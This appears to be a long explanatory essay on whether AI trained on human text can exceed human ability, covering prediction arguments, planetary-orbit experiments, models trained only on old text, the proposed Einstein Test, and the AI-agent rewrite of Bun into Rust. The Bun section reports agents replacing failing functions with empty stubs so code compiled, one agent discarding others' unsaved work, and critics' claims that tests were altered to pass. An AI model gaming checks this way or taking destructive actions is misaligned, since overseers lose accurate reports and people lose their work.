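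$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here *r_a*(*x*) is how well *a* answers question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that a text on that question comes from *a*. The condition holds if, on the whole, experts who know more about a question also write more about it. Selection can then work without a low temperature, because Proposition 1 applies only if every expert writes equally often about everything.

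Skill generalization means answering a question that none of the sources could answer alone. For example, if one expert knows who is mayor of a town and another knows where that person was born, only someone who has read both can name the mayor's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 worked examples that each combined facts within a single area of expertise. The model then correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that required combining facts from different areas. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common birthplace, would have scored 20 per cent. Rewording the individual facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

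The model knew almost all of the individual facts, so most of its wrong answers came from failing to combine them. This bears on Patel's question about overlooked cures, because a model can know both halves of an argument and still not reach the conclusion. When the researchers let the model write down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose to over 60 per cent. Writing out the mayor's name splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. Models trained to reason at length routinely write out such steps. But the researchers supplied the questions, as the Imperial group did for Google's co-scientist.

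The classification omits what the researchers call skill discovery, and none of their experiments required a model to work out a fact that did not follow from the experts' facts. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that the chess result is limited, because removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

### Five ways an imitator could win

An earlier essay, Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), gives a longer list: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. The first two correspond to denoising and selection. Cunningham points out that specialization has a weakness, because the people who write most about a subject are not always the best informed. A model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

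Interpolation resembles skill generalization, and his mathematical version shows the assumption behind it. Suppose a field with fertiliser and irrigation yields 10 tonnes. One farmer has found that leaving out the fertiliser reduces the harvest to 6 tonnes, and another that leaving out the irrigation reduces it to 8. A model that has read both accounts can subtract 4 and 2 from 10 and predict 4 tonnes for a field with neither, which neither farmer could have done alone. This prediction is correct only if the two effects add up, and the farmers' reports don't support that assumption over others. If fertiliser does nothing on dry soil, for example, the field would yield 8 tonnes, which is also compatible with both reports.

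Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't explain. Many people find it easier to recognise a good summary than to write one. Cunningham cites a study in which readers preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though he notes that the human writers may have been attempting a different task. The model had also learned from people's ratings of summaries, so its success is weak evidence about what imitation alone can achieve.

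Cunningham uses "priors" to mean the expectations a learner brings to the data. A model that expects different patterns than people do might notice a regularity in their observations that they had missed. Its answer could then depend heavily on how a request is worded. The model might follow the astronomers' mistaken theory if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but give the correct position if asked to complete a report that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people in this way, and he described the evidence for superhuman imitation in general as unclear. Many tests treat human answers as correct, so they would mark a model wrong whenever it was right and the human answer was not.

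He also distinguishes three degrees of success: a model might have a smaller error than the average person, the best person overall, or whoever is best on each question. The chess models beat the best player in their training data overall. Averaging alone can't easily meet the third and hardest standard, because someone in a large enough crowd has usually found the right move already.

### Does prediction reward more than human ability?

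A more general argument is that predicting human text well can require abilities that no human has. In the best-known version, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author only has to pick two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiply them. To predict what follows "8633", a model must find the factors, which is harder, and no one knows a practical way to do this when the primes are very large. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is a similar case, as is predicting the ammonia level in the medical report.

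The argument also applies to records of what machines have done. The web contains games that chess programs played against each other at a level far above any human player. People posted those games, but a model could predict the moves well only by playing about as well as the programs.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Someone who can predict exactly which errors you will make understands you better than you understand yourself, and an actress who reproduces your errors on stage need not be prone to them. But a perfect predictor of 1000-rated chess games, sampled at a temperature of 1, would still play like a 1000-rated player, whatever else it had learned. Getting stronger play from it requires asking for something other than the most faithful imitation.

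Factoring shows how far a model's ability can fall short of what its training rewards. Training rewards a model for predicting the factors of a large number but doesn't give it a method for finding them, and Yudkowsky agrees that a language model won't succeed with large primes. The reward may also be tiny. If one token in a billion belongs to a list of factors, and perfect factoring would save 10 bits on each of those tokens, the average loss would fall by a hundred-millionth of a bit per token. A model with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by learning other things.

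Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed its claim that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. One replied that people face open-ended prediction tasks too, such as when physicists who analyse particle collisions have to predict the output of very complicated detectors. This reader argued that people and language models differ in the data they receive, their design and their computing capacity. Other readers defended the essay as making a narrower point, that the incentive to improve does not stop at the human level. That point is sound, and it means that human authorship of the training text does not by itself impose a limit, but it does not show how far an actual model will get.

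### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The If Anyone Builds It page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* applies the argument to a scientific discovery. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars night after night without finding the laws of its motion. Johannes Kepler later used his records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would predict better if it worked out how planets move, so training would reward that. The page again leaves open whether present methods can achieve this.

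Researchers have trained language models on text with early cutoff dates, but the closest test of the Brahe example uses simulated planets. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues generated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. They trained a 109-million-parameter model, with the same kind of neural network as a language model, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

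They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained it on a small sample of correct forces to predict the rest, which should be easy for a system that already uses gravity to predict orbits. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best fit those predictions, they got a different one for each of five collections of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass, and did not involve distance. The same search found Newton's law in the predictions of a comparison system that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

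Models of the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always proposed legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces while still getting the set of legal moves right. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

These results weaken the Brahe argument's claim that a model will gain scientific insight, but not its narrower claim that a model can learn to predict things the person keeping the records could not. The orbit model did that without learning any law that would apply to a different problem.

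Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa's group had represented the planets' positions. The orbit model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information about which points were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up. Their model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had, when it could use a long stretch of past positions, but calculated forces, as Newton had, when they restricted it to the most recent ones.

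Their simulations were simpler, with a single planet moving around a fixed sun. The model always had to predict the next position, and whether it found ellipses or forces depended on how much of the past the researchers let it see, not on the reward for good prediction. Unlike Brahe's successors, the researchers already knew that under Newton's law a planet's next position depends only on its most recent ones, and they restricted the model accordingly. Scientists looking for an unknown law would have to guess which restrictions to impose, although many laws of physics share this one.

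## Models trained only on text from before 1900, 1913 or 1931

When a current model makes a discovery, it is hard to rule out that the answer was in its training data, as Mestre suspects of the enzyme system. A model that has read nothing written after a fixed date would remove that doubt, and we already know what people discovered after that date. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, proposed such a test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes it as giving an AI system everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

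General relativity replaced Newton's force of gravity with geometry. Matter curves space and time, and planets and falling stones follow the straightest possible paths. Much of the material for the theory was in print before 1911. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and in 1905 Einstein had published special relativity, his theory of space, time and motion without gravity. In 1907 he added the equivalence principle, the idea that no experiment inside a small closed room can show whether the room is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. He had also concluded from it that gravity bends light.

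The cutoff date therefore greatly affects how much a model would have to discover. A model with a 1911 cutoff could learn the founding idea of general relativity from its training text and would have to find only the geometry and the equations, while one with a 1900 cutoff would have to find all three. Language matters too, because Einstein published in German and the historical models built so far were trained almost entirely on English text.

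### The Einstein Test

A more general proposal, the Einstein Test, applies the same idea to any major scientific breakthrough. It has five steps:

1. Developers submit their system, and an expert committee then chooses a historical breakthrough for it to attempt.
2. The committee assembles the knowledge available before that breakthrough. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test.
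3. A testing team presents the unsolved problems of the period, in words that do not point towards the solution.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the results.
5. The system passes if it arrives at a theory equivalent to the historical one, or at a better one.

The fourth step gives the system feedback from the world, so passing it would not show that reading alone was enough. The third step is the hardest to carry out fairly. Physicists in 1900 faced many puzzling results, and part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which of them mattered. If the prompt describes only those results, the system doesn't have to pick them out itself. And if science is the work of a community, as the sociologist Harry Collins holds, a single system is an odd substitute for it.

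### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla tried a small version of the experiment with Machina Mirabilis, a 3.3-billion-parameter model he trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He described observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and asked the model to explain them. A few answers came close to those theories. One was that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and another was that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region.

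Neither answer amounts to a theory. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in units whose energy depends on the light's frequency, and this link made the idea testable. Newton had argued for the looser idea that light is made of particles in 1704, and nineteenth-century books discuss his view at length. The answer's mention of energy is closer to Einstein than to Newton, but one sentence is too little to show which idea it came from.

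Hla had doubts too. Modern language models had written some of the training examples and judged the answers, so modern ideas may have reached Machina Mirabilis through them. His prompts also framed each puzzle and put the relevant observations side by side.

The model's weak general ability is another reason for caution. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it under its other name, GPT-1900, on multiple-choice school science questions. The base model scored 23.9 per cent on the harder set, about the same as random guessing, since most of the questions have four options. A model this weak is unlikely to have reasoned its way to the equivalence principle. Lucky wording or hints from modern models are more likely explanations.

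### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. General relativity was 15 years old by then, so talkie cannot take Hassabis's test. They suggest testing it on later ideas and inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the patents for the helicopter and for xerography, the process used in photocopiers. They do not claim that talkie has reinvented any of them.

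To see how much the old text limited talkie's performance, its developers trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web pages. On average, talkie did worse than the modern model on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would not have made sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language comprehension and on handling numbers.

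Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the many errors software made in reading scanned pages. According to *Introducing talkie*, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained, with equal computation, on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer reading software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment. The older software has most trouble with complicated layouts, so it probably transcribed pages of equations badly, and a physics test depends on those pages.

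The clearest attempt to take talkie beyond its training text used Python, a programming language from 1991. Levine and colleagues gave a series of historical models and their modern counterparts a few example functions, asked for new ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This standard is lenient, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would solve about 63 per cent of the problems. The historical models still did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

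Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but such a short function has only a few places where changing one symbol leaves a working program, so the model might have found the right change by luck in 100 attempts. The result does show that a model can write working code in a language that did not exist when its training text was written, if the prompt includes examples of that language.

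The same researchers measured how improbable the wording of nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events was under talkie. They used bits per byte, which is the training loss per byte of text instead of per token. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On a different list of events, Luo and colleagues found an average of 1.14 bits per byte before talkie's cutoff and 1.61 after it, a difference of about 47 bits over a 100-character description.

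This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a word such as "transistor" raises the surprise whether or not the event was predictable. A better test would compare the probability the model gives to an event that happened with the probability it gives to an equally modern-sounding event that didn't happen. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers in conversation described a second world war as unlikely, though they included China and Japan among the possible flashpoints. Talkie also predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

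That answer suggests that a cutoff date only loosely determines a model's point of view. Luo and colleagues trained their own model on text up to 1913, but most of the words in that text come from the nineteenth century. Papers of the Royal Society make up only 0.13 per cent of it. A model trained on such a collection learns far more about Victorian life than about the physics of 1913.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their project page still listed it as a plan, and other researchers were still using the 13-billion-parameter version. Levine and colleagues also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

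One of those studies, *Chronologic* (2026), tested how well models represent the past. The conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge of the period, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. But when the researchers scored a smaller group of models by the probability each gave to authentic answers, the base version of talkie came first in every category. Talkie therefore models how people wrote before 1931 well, but is poor at recalling what they knew. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) add in *Time Machine Experiments* that talkie is less able than current leading models to stay coherent through long conversations, which would be a serious handicap on a problem that took Einstein about eight years.

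### Later knowledge in old collections

A cutoff works only if the documents carry the right dates. A 1925 book may have a preface from 1960, and a library catalogue may list the wrong date. The developers of talkie used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases. *Introducing talkie* reports that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could still clearly give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

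Luo and colleagues tried to keep a stricter cutoff. They trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. They taught it to converse with answers built from passages in the old texts. Each answer could contain only words from its passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". They asked this model and several others about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. A model received credit if it added correct information to the description in the question.

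| | Machina Mirabilis | 1913 model | talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Easier school science questions | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Harder school science questions | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled | 13.5% | 20.3% | 53.3% |
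| Events after the cutoff recalled | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The science scores come from the base models and the event scores from conversational versions. The low figures for later events probably understate how many leaked into the training text, because the 1913 model recalled only a fifth of the events it was supposed to know and would presumably miss most leaked ones too. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3 per cent of the later events are in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an event from before the cutoff.

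Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their likely sources. The model knew that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, a fact that appears in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. An earlier version knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. Both series began before 1913, and the library's records gave each series' starting year, so later volumes passed the filter.

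A very small amount of leaked text might spoil a discovery test. A 500-token encyclopedia entry on relativity would be about one part in 100 million of the 1913 model's training text. Even if the model could not recite the entry, researchers could not rule out that the entry had influenced it.

Modern knowledge can also enter during post-training. Talkie's developers used two current models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to its period, and after post-training the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a web article. A judge that chooses the better of two answers passes on at most one bit of information, but 20,000 choices could pass on up to 20,000 bits, enough to encode a page of text.

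These models are somewhat better than their scores imply. In one test, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite the scenes in the style of the 1800s. The 1913 model's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. On the rewritten scenes, talkie scored 52.3 per cent, nearly as much as Qwen3-4B.

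That is still far too weak for a failure to derive general relativity to reveal much about the old texts. To interpret such a failure, researchers could test whether a modern twin of the same size can derive the theory from the evidence available in 1911. If the twin also failed, even though its training text covers general relativity, the obvious explanation would be that both models are too small.

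To show that a model had succeeded, researchers would need to avoid picking out favourable answers afterwards. If 1 per cent of a model's answers resemble Einstein's ideas by chance, someone who reads 500 answers will find about five that do. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the prompts and the number of attempts in advance. They could also include puzzles whose most natural explanation later turned out to be wrong.

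### Zahavy's argument about the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is not size. His argument starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, which *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) dates to 1952. The diagram puts experience (observations and measurements) at the bottom and axioms (the basic principles of a theory) above it. Scientists deduce consequences from the axioms and compare them with experience, but they can't logically derive the axioms from experience and have to reach them by an intuitive jump.

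Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, identifies the jump with abduction, one of three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Astronomy provides an example of each:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Newton's law and a planet's position and speed give its future path |
| Induction | Cases and results | A rule | Many recorded positions of Mars suggest that it moves in an ellipse |
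| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule | Newton's law and the irregular motion of Uranus suggest an unseen planet |

The unseen planet was Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and Newton's law of gravity had to change to account for Mercury's orbit.

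Zahavy believes that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He accepts that a modern model, given the assumptions, could plausibly have done the deductive part of Einstein's work. But he considers the models "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to those assumptions.

This is too strong as a claim about all abduction. Doctors infer a case from a rule and a surprising result whenever they work back from symptoms to a disease. Google's co-scientist did something similar when it inferred how the same DNA could spread among very different bacteria. Zahavy's definition mentions a new rule only in parentheses, but his argument depends on it, because general relativity required a new law, while explaining the observations that led to Neptune required only a new planet. *The Socratic PAUSE* makes the milder claim that AI systems now contribute at every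 step of Einstein's diagram, although not equally well.

### Why the data did not point to general relativity

Zahavy mainly argues against the view, which he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that scientific discovery is a form of data compression. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy objects that physicists before 1915 had almost no observations that Newton's theory failed to explain, so a better theory would have had almost nothing to compress.

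One striking fact was already part of Newton's theory. An object's inertial mass, *m_i*, measures how strongly it resists being pushed, and its gravitational mass, *m_g*, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If *g* is the strength of gravity, the object falls with acceleration *a*:

$$m_i a=m_g g \quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g$$

All objects fall equally fast only if their inertial and gravitational masses are always equal. Newton confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. Newton's theory assumes the equality without explaining it.

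The only known anomaly was Mercury's. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was shifting by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted, or roughly an eightieth of a degree. Many explanations could produce one small number. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the shift to dust near the Sun. Earlier, in 1894, Asaph Hall had proposed that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton had said, as 1/*r*^(2+δ) instead of 1/*r*². For a nearly circular orbit, this moves the closest point by about πδ radians on each revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions in a century, and 43 seconds of arc is 0.000208 radians:

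$$\delta\approx\frac{0.000208}{415\,\pi}\approx 0.00000016$$

Hall's change removed the anomaly in Mercury's motion by adding a single number, though measurements of the Moon's orbit soon counted against it. General relativity needs ten linked equations, so a program looking for the shortest description of Mercury's motion would have selected Hall's change. A model that repeated expert opinion might have given dust as the explanation.

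Compression can still be defended, because a good theory must also be consistent with other theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Special relativity had strong support from experiments on light and electricity. The written record in 1911 therefore contained a conflict between two successful theories, which could be found by deduction without a jump.

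The conflict could be resolved in more than one way. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a different theory of gravity in 1912 and 1913 that also agreed with special relativity. It did not explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but a physicist who attributed the anomaly to dust had little reason to reject the theory for that. It also implied that gravity does not bend light, and measurements of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919 supported Einstein's prediction that it does. A system that produced Nordström's theory from the text of 1911 would fail the Einstein Test despite having reasoned well, because it had no means to evaluate its idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the ability to evaluate ideas essential.

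### Does the jump need simulated sensation?

According to Zahavy, Einstein made his jump by imagining physical situations and connecting abstract symbols with what a body would feel in them. Most famously, he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. Zahavy concludes that an artificial scientist needs a world model that simulates physical situations consistently and in more than one medium. The artificial scientist would also have to turn what happens in the simulation into axioms, which he regards as the critical bottleneck.

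But a few lines of algebra give the same result as the falling person. Let *x* be an object's height above the ground and ξ its height measured from a point that falls freely beside it:

$$m\ddot{x}=-mg,\qquad \xi=x+\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ddot{\xi}=-mg+mg=0$$

To someone who is falling, gravity has disappeared. The calculation works only if inertial and gravitational mass are equal, so that one *m* can stand for both. Doing it does not require having a body, and everything it uses was in print long before 1900.

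Einstein's bolder claim was that the same holds for all of physics, including light. He could not have learned this from his senses, because while a beam of light crosses a room two metres wide, gravity pulls it down by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. A simulation based on everyday experience would leave the effect out, and one based on Newton's laws would reproduce Newton's predictions.

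Physical imagination may still help scientists decide which questions to pursue. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) recall in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electromagnetism partly by picturing tiny vortices, a mechanism that physicists later discarded while keeping his equations. This supports Zahavy's view that physical pictures are useful, but also suggests they need not be accurate. Researchers could test whether a model needs such pictures by training two models on the same historical text and giving only one a simulator. They would have to make sure that the simulator did not contain physics discovered after the text was written.

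### Prediction without principles

Vafa and colleagues' experiment with simulated planets casts doubt on another part of Zahavy's account, his concession that the models have mastered induction. Their model predicted orbits well without finding a single law of gravity. Scarce data cannot explain this failure because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it persisted with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens, nearly as many as Machina Mirabilis had for all human knowledge before 1900.

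Liu and colleagues obtained Newtonian forces by redesigning the model, without giving it sensations or thought experiments. For this law, then, the model had lacked only a suitable design. But the people who redesigned it already knew the law, and the model was small, specialized and had not been trained on any physics texts.

Shalyt and colleagues see a wider trend away from explanation. Early discovery programs such as BACON searched for formulas that fitted the data. More recent successes, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately but don't produce laws. The researchers sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and place general relativity in the last group. They give examples of AI discoveries for the first two groups and put a question mark for the third.

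That question mark fits Zahavy's claim, but Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to human incentives, because developers have mostly built and rewarded systems for accurate prediction. They believe the systems lack the ability to pose the right questions and invent guiding principles, and they propose to develop that ability. AlphaFold and GraphCast were never meant to produce a new framework for physics, so their failure to do so is not evidence that a language model could not.

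## How a text predictor is made to act: the rewriting of Bun

Machina Mirabilis and talkie only answered questions. To act, a language model also needs a goal and a program that turns its output into actions on something outside the text. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner gave Claude both. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, into the programming language Rust in 11 days.

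Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release each piece of memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Bun used more and more memory when its programmers forgot to do this, and it could crash when they released the same piece twice. Rust, the new language, releases memory automatically and rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust.

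He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. But even Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and thinks poorly of Bun's code, accepts that the translation succeeded. Kelley (2026) admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he had not expected the technology to be good enough.

### What Sumner decided and what the agents decided

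Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines. Other agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory, and Sumner read over their conclusions. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to many copies of a model. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth fixed them. At the busiest times, 64 copies worked at once.

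| Sumner decided | The agents decided |
|---|---|
| To use Rust, and to replace all the code at once | How to write each file in Rust |
| To keep Bun's design and translate it closely | How long the program needed each piece of memory |
| What each stage had to achieve | How to correct each compiler error and failed test |
| Which new rules to impose when agents went wrong | Which faults to report in other agents' code |
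| When to adopt the new version | Where to move code whose parts depended on each other in a circle |

About two minutes into the main run, one agent set aside unsaved changes in a folder it shared with others, another brought them back, and then an agent discarded the unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, which means translating it without errors into a form a computer can run. They replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled, but those functions no longer did anything. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

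For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and adjusted the workflows. But the agents could work for hours without him. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning, and that Bun's team slept for part of that time. The agents chose for themselves how to carry out a plan that someone else had made.

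### The tests, and what they missed

When the agents had translated every file, the new code didn't run. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the 64 copies. The agents then worked through Bun's own tests, which could run on both the old and new versions because they were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

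He reports that no one skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* mentions critics who said some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, since a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted.

Kelley's better objection is that the same tests had missed all the memory errors that made Sumner want to leave Zig, so there was little reason to expect them to catch every mistake in a million lines that nobody had fully read. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed. In one, the Zig code made a check that also registered a file for reloading. The Rust version looked nearly identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the finished program, so the file was registered only in the version that programmers use for debugging.

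Kelley's objection would be stronger against a new program than against a translation. The agents could compare every Rust file with its Zig original, and the aim was to preserve Bun's behaviour, not to prove it correct. By July Sumner had fixed the 19 faults, and the new version was free of 128 faults in the last Zig version.

Anthropic moved its coding tool, Claude Code, to the Rust version in June. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet out. The public release took longer. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, collected a series of missed dates, beginning with 7 July. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the release on 20 August, 98 days after Sumner adopted the code. The delay included a good deal of other work, but the 11 days covered only the time needed to pass the tests, and the team was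 not yet ready to release the code at that point.

According to the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, repeating the translation would require an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

### One bug in the agent loop

The program that turns a model's output into actions, often called a harness, repeats a short cycle:

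1. The harness gives the model a text containing the goal, the rules and a list of available tools.
2. The model continues the text with a proposed action, such as a command to open a file.
3. The harness carries out the command.
4. It adds the result to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and proposes the next action. The cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

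If *x_t* is the text at step *t*, *a_t* the action and *o_t* the result, then:

$$a_t\sim p(\cdot\mid x_t),\qquad o_t=E(a_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t\,a_t\,o_t$$

Here *p* is the same kind of prediction the model learned to make in pretraining, and *E* is whatever the action affects. The model's parameters are frozen, so any information it gains during the task has to be in the text.

In one cycle that caught a bug, an agent was translating a file that lets Bun start other programs. It proposed Rust code that used libuv, a C library, to close the channel between Bun and the other program. The compiler accepted the code. The workflow then gave the change to a second copy of Claude, without the first copy's reasoning, and told it to assume the code was wrong. The second copy noticed that libuv does not close a channel immediately. It keeps the memory address and finishes a moment later, after Rust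 would have automatically released the memory. Libuv would then use the released memory and release it again. With this objection added to the text, the next action was to change one line so that Rust left the memory for libuv to release.

The compiler could not find this error because it cannot check what a C library does with memory. The reviewer could, but it was the same model that wrote the code, so it may miss the same bugs. Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of bugs will together miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 20 per cent if they overlook the same ones. Likewise, a vote among chess players does not help when they all fall for the same trap. The tests gave feedback that did not depend on Claude's opinion.

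By Sumner's figures, the agents read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or 113 tokens read for each one written. The ratio is this high because the model rereads the accumulated text at each step of the cycle. Most of that text was stored from earlier steps, so processing it again took much less computation.

### ReAct and Auto-GPT

Yao, Zhao and colleagues described the basic cycle in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, takes an action and then reads an observation of the result. The researchers gave a few examples of this cycle to Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and no special training for the task. In a text game about household tasks, such as finding a mug and putting it in a cupboard, PaLM succeeded 71 per cent of the time with its best set of examples. Without written thoughts, its best result was 45 per cent.

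The cycle was less useful for questions that PaLM could look up on Wikipedia. PaLM answered 27.4 per cent correctly when it used the cycle to search, and 29.4 per cent when it reasoned from memory. In a sample of failures that the researchers read, invented facts caused 56 per cent of the failures from memory and none of those with searching. But faulty reasoning caused 47 per cent of the failures with searching, including cases where the model kept repeating the same steps instead of changing a plan that wasn't working.

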